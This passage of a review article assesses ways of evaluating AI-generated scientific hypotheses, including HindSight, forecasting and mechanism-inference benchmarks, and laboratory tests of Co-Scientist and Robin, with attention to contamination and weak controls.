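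Si and colleagues also found that an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few ideas, but they are a reason to be cautious about using experts' first impressions as the standard for model judges.

At the study's rates of pay, the finished projects and their reviews cost roughly $120,000, not counting computing. This paid for results on 43 ideas in a field where experiments are computer programs. The outcome was still a set of reviewers' scores, although the reviewers now had evidence on which to base them.

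### Waiting for the literature

A cheaper method is to compare hypotheses with papers that other scientists publish later. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters, write 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of the ideas, the program gave the model a real paper to start from and retrieved others, all from before June 2023. For the other half, it gave the model only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared every idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

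The program finds the 20 papers most similar to each idea. Any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 counts as a match. Each matching paper p gets an impact score

h(p) = 0.6c + 0.4v

where c is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the whole collection, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the score of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

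The ideas written with retrieved papers averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. A model judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. One reason may be that the judge did not mark down vague ideas. It gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems, which was too broad to match any paper.

The test is vulnerable to contamination, however, because Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023, six months past the date when the "future" begins. The data could include papers the model was supposed to predict, so the six months weaken the test, though Jiang describes them as a safety margin. In Jiang's main example of a success, the system proposed an adapter for controlling an image generator, and the program matched the proposal to *IP-Adapter* (August 2023), a paper with 1,397 citations. The model may have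 recalled that paper from its training data. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so memorization alone doesn't explain the gap between them, but the retrieved papers may have helped the model recall more.

The score also depends less on citations than it appears to. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 before anyone cites it, and the median idea written with retrieved papers scored 0.403, so citations added almost nothing. For a typical idea, the score depends mostly on whether one of up to 20 similar papers appeared at a leading conference.

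A match also doesn't mean that the paper makes the same claim. Almost all similarity scores between texts about AI fell between 0.91 and 0.98, and at a threshold of 0.93 nearly every idea matched something. Because the range is so narrow, the program can probably detect a shared topic more reliably than a shared hypothesis. For example, a proposal that a method will work could match a paper showing that it fails.

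Among ideas written with retrieved papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But a truly unusual idea would also resemble fewer later papers, and Jiang acknowledges that the method could undervalue such ideas.

Citations measure attention rather than truth, and better matching would not change that. Researchers cite a paper because it provides a useful tool, because many people work on its subject, or because they want to dispute it. Vosgerau's 1973 report on magnesium and migraine received almost no citations, although later studies supported it. HindSight would also give a score of 0 both to an idea that failed and to one that nobody tried. By the time 30 months of papers have accumulated, developers have usually replaced the model that wrote the ideas.

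### Forecasting what scientists will find

If a model could predict which hypotheses would succeed, researchers could evaluate them without waiting for later results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned the advances into questions about whether an advance would happen, by what approach, and when. They also asked the models to design their own solutions.

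The models were good at recognising a likely approach. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79.2% of the time. But it answered only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50% and always answering "no" would give 57%. Its own solutions scored 5.0 out of 10 overall but 3.3 for agreement with what the scientists had done. On average, it predicted that advances would appear 9.5 months later than they did.

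The yes-or-no result is hard to interpret. One question was whether scientists would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of compound strengthens the pain relief of opioids in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by a given date. That reasoning is sensible for an arbitrary finding, but Wu and colleagues had written the question from a paper that reported this one.

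GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, even though that data could have covered them. The low score may reflect how the questions are built as well as a lack of foresight. The contrast with the multiple-choice questions still matters for hypothesis generation, because those questions reveal that someone solved the problem and include the solution among the options. A laboratory deciding what to test has neither piece of information.

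Searching the web for material from before the cutoff improved the forecasts but did not close the gap. Newer models had also improved much more at writing detailed solutions than at anticipating the ones the scientists actually used. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the specificity score rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for agreement with the scientists' approach rose from 2.2 to 3.3.

### Testing explanations on data

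Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, avoid waiting for later results by creating data whose explanation they already know. They take a mechanism proposed in a paper, express it as equations, and use these to calculate outcomes for the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. They then add some noise. In a chemistry task, for example, the share of the desired product might depend on the concentration of an ingredient, the catalyst's surface state and prior treatment, and the stage of the reaction.

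An AI agent analyses part of the data and writes an explanation in ordinary prose. A second model reads the explanation, but not the data, and predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The predictions are for comparisons that the researchers withheld from the agent, and the score is the share that are correct. An explanation can therefore get full marks however it is worded, which is a clear advantage over comparing it with a reference text.

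The 300 tasks have two controls. In the first, the second model receives no hypothesis, which shows whether it could guess the answers from the questions alone. In the second, it receives a mismatched hypothesis, which shows whether any scientific-sounding explanation would be enough. The researchers also gave it the true mechanism to measure how well it could predict from a correct explanation.

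| What the second model received | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Explanation from AI-Scientist-v2, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Explanation from Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

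GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% on the hard tasks, but this is much less impressive given that a control with a mismatched explanation scored only nine points lower. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and AI-Scientist-v2 beat that control on the hard tasks. This doesn't show that the other agents' explanations were worthless, because between 11 and 86 of each general-purpose agent's 300 answers were missing or invalid and received the score for no hypothesis.

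Xie and colleagues classed a task as hard if a simple method that looks at one factor at a time got at least six of ten comparisons wrong. An agent that reported the obvious trends would therefore do badly on these tasks, and could easily do worse than an explanation unrelated to the data.

A second measure takes confidence into account by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability that the second model gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and giving each of the three answers an equal chance would score ln 3, or about 1.10. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations scored 0.93 on the easy tasks and 1.39 on the hard ones, while the mismatched hypotheses scored 2.92 and 3.15. Every agent's explanations scored better than the mismatched hypotheses, so they at least led to fewer confident mistakes.

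In a further test on 40 tasks, the researchers gave two agents summaries of how the outcome varied with the conditions. The summaries contained no new data, yet both agents' scores rose by ten percentage points. The agents had evidently missed patterns in the data they already had. Asking them to keep structured records of their own findings raised their scores by only about two points.

Using a known mechanism makes scoring possible but also makes the test artificial. Xie and colleagues replaced the specialist terms in the data so that agents couldn't rely on remembered papers, but a scientist studying a real catalyst would use knowledge from earlier papers. Real phenomena may also have causes that the dataset doesn't record.

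*TruthInsightBench* (2026) instead uses the real data from 40 published studies and lets the agent decide what to claim, even if its conclusion differs from the original. A model judge marks each claim on 29 points, most of which concern the evidence for it, and gives no credit for a test that the agent proposed but never ran.

Four agents, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned 78% to 81% of the marks for evidence that a reader can trace from the data to the claim, but only 11% to 16% for controls and 9% to 14% for robustness. These are serious omissions. An agent that finds a difference between two groups of cells could shuffle the group labels and repeat the analysis. If the difference remained, it would come from the method rather than the cells. Comparing the explanation with a simpler one would show whether its extra complexity is necessary,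 and repeating the analysis on a different sample would show whether the result depends on a few unusual cells.

The agents also earned almost no marks for confirming a claim on independent data, although some tasks had no suitable data for this. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in both the agents' model and the judge, and left a fuller check of the judge for later. Even a high score would show only that the available data support the claim well.

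### Testing in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments are the most direct test, but they are so expensive that researchers try only a handful of candidates. The table lists the main tests of single treatments for Co-Scientist and for FutureHouse's Robin.

| Test | Candidates tested | Who chose them | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first test | 5 drugs | Oncologists, from the system's top 30 | Cells without leukaemia | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
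| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 drugs | Experts, from the system's suggestions | Cells without leukaemia | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Robin, eye disease, first round | 5 treatments | Researchers took the top five in Robin's ranking | Cells given only the solvent | 1 led to follow-up work |
| Robin, eye disease, second round | 10 drugs | Researchers, from Robin's new suggestions | Cells given only the solvent | 1 had the strongest effect |

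These comparisons show whether a drug had an effect, but not whether the system is good at choosing drugs. To judge that, researchers would need to test drugs that oncologists had picked without the system, and others picked at random from the same list. Many drugs harm cells in a dish, so three successes out of five could be remarkable or ordinary. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The oncologists' choices also make it hard to separate their skill from the system's.

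#### Co-Scientist

Some of the successful ideas were not entirely new. One of the first three drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier, in patients who had not yet been treated. For the second test, Gottweis and colleagues told the system to avoid drugs with existing evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. It suggested KIRA6. Scientists had already studied the drug's target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6 itself.

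KIRA6's effect varied widely between leukaemia cell lines. It halved the growth of one line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for cells without leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more toxic to the comparison cells than to them. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, though this would need further testing.

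The system also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three, and drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Gottweis and colleagues caution that success in cells or tissue does not guarantee success in patients.

In another case, a group at Imperial College London had discovered how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing the result, they asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to enter a wider range of hosts.

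An unpublished answer is a good safeguard against contamination, but there is a dispute about how much the group's earlier work had revealed. In 2023 the group had already published a paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. The system still had to connect the variety of tails with the variety of hosts, but that is a much smaller step than discovering that the DNA uses phage tails. This was also a single case, and the scientists who chose the question already knew the answer.

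#### Robin

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, asked their system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin suggested helping retinal cells clear away waste. It proposed a way to measure this and ranked 30 existing drugs and other compounds. The researchers tested the top five themselves by measuring how many fluorescent beads the cells took in. They used beads because they were easier to obtain than the fragments of light-sensing cells Robin had recommended, which are closer to the waste in a real eye.

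One of the five, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected, analysed the results, and proposed further candidates. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold according to Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold according to a human analysis of the same experiment. The difference is large enough to change how promising the drug looks. Analysts have to decide which cells and signals to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the conclusions.

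The idea also had a clear precedent. Scientists had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for other eye diseases, and Robin's search had found a paper showing that one of these drugs, Y-27632, helps some human retinal cells take in material. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration because of this effect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse responded to people who called the idea obvious by arguing that its benefit to patients matters more than how obvious it was. His argument is reasonable for medicine, but it leaves open how much we can learn from the case about Robin's originality.

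The claims for Robin had become more modest by the time it appeared in Nature, alongside Co-Scientist. The 2025 preprint announced "a novel treatment", while the published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates". *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests in primary human cells, which come directly from donors and are usually more realistic than long-established cell lines. These tests can't show whether ripasudil would protect patients' sight.

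Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both systems' hypotheses as largely straightforward proposals that a certain drug will treat a certain disease. They resemble Swanson's pairing of fish oil with Raynaud's disease, although both systems also give reasons. These pairs suit laboratory testing because the drugs already exist and a cell experiment is fairly quick. Testing a proposal for a new material or a theory of ageing could take much longer.

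### Simulating the experiments

Developers who want a system to learn from its failures may need hundreds of results, far more than most laboratories can provide. MOOSE-Chem3, a 2025 successor to MOOSE-Chem, uses a simulator instead of laboratory experiments. The system chooses a hypothesis to test, gets a result from the simulator, and uses that result to choose the next hypothesis. It can learn, for example, that hypotheses containing a particular component tend to do well.

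The simulator calculates each result from how closely a hypothesis resembles a hidden published one, then adds noise to imitate the uncertainty of real experiments. This makes thousands of trials practical, but the simulator, like the Matched Score, counts a valid alternative as a failure. A system that learned from those results would get better at finding the published answer and might learn to avoid good alternatives.

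A hypothesis can also get a high similarity score and still fail in a real experiment. A recipe that matches the published one except for its solvent may produce nothing, while the simulator would probably report a near success. Developers could measure this risk by testing the system on laboratory records that include failed experiments, but chemists rarely publish such records.
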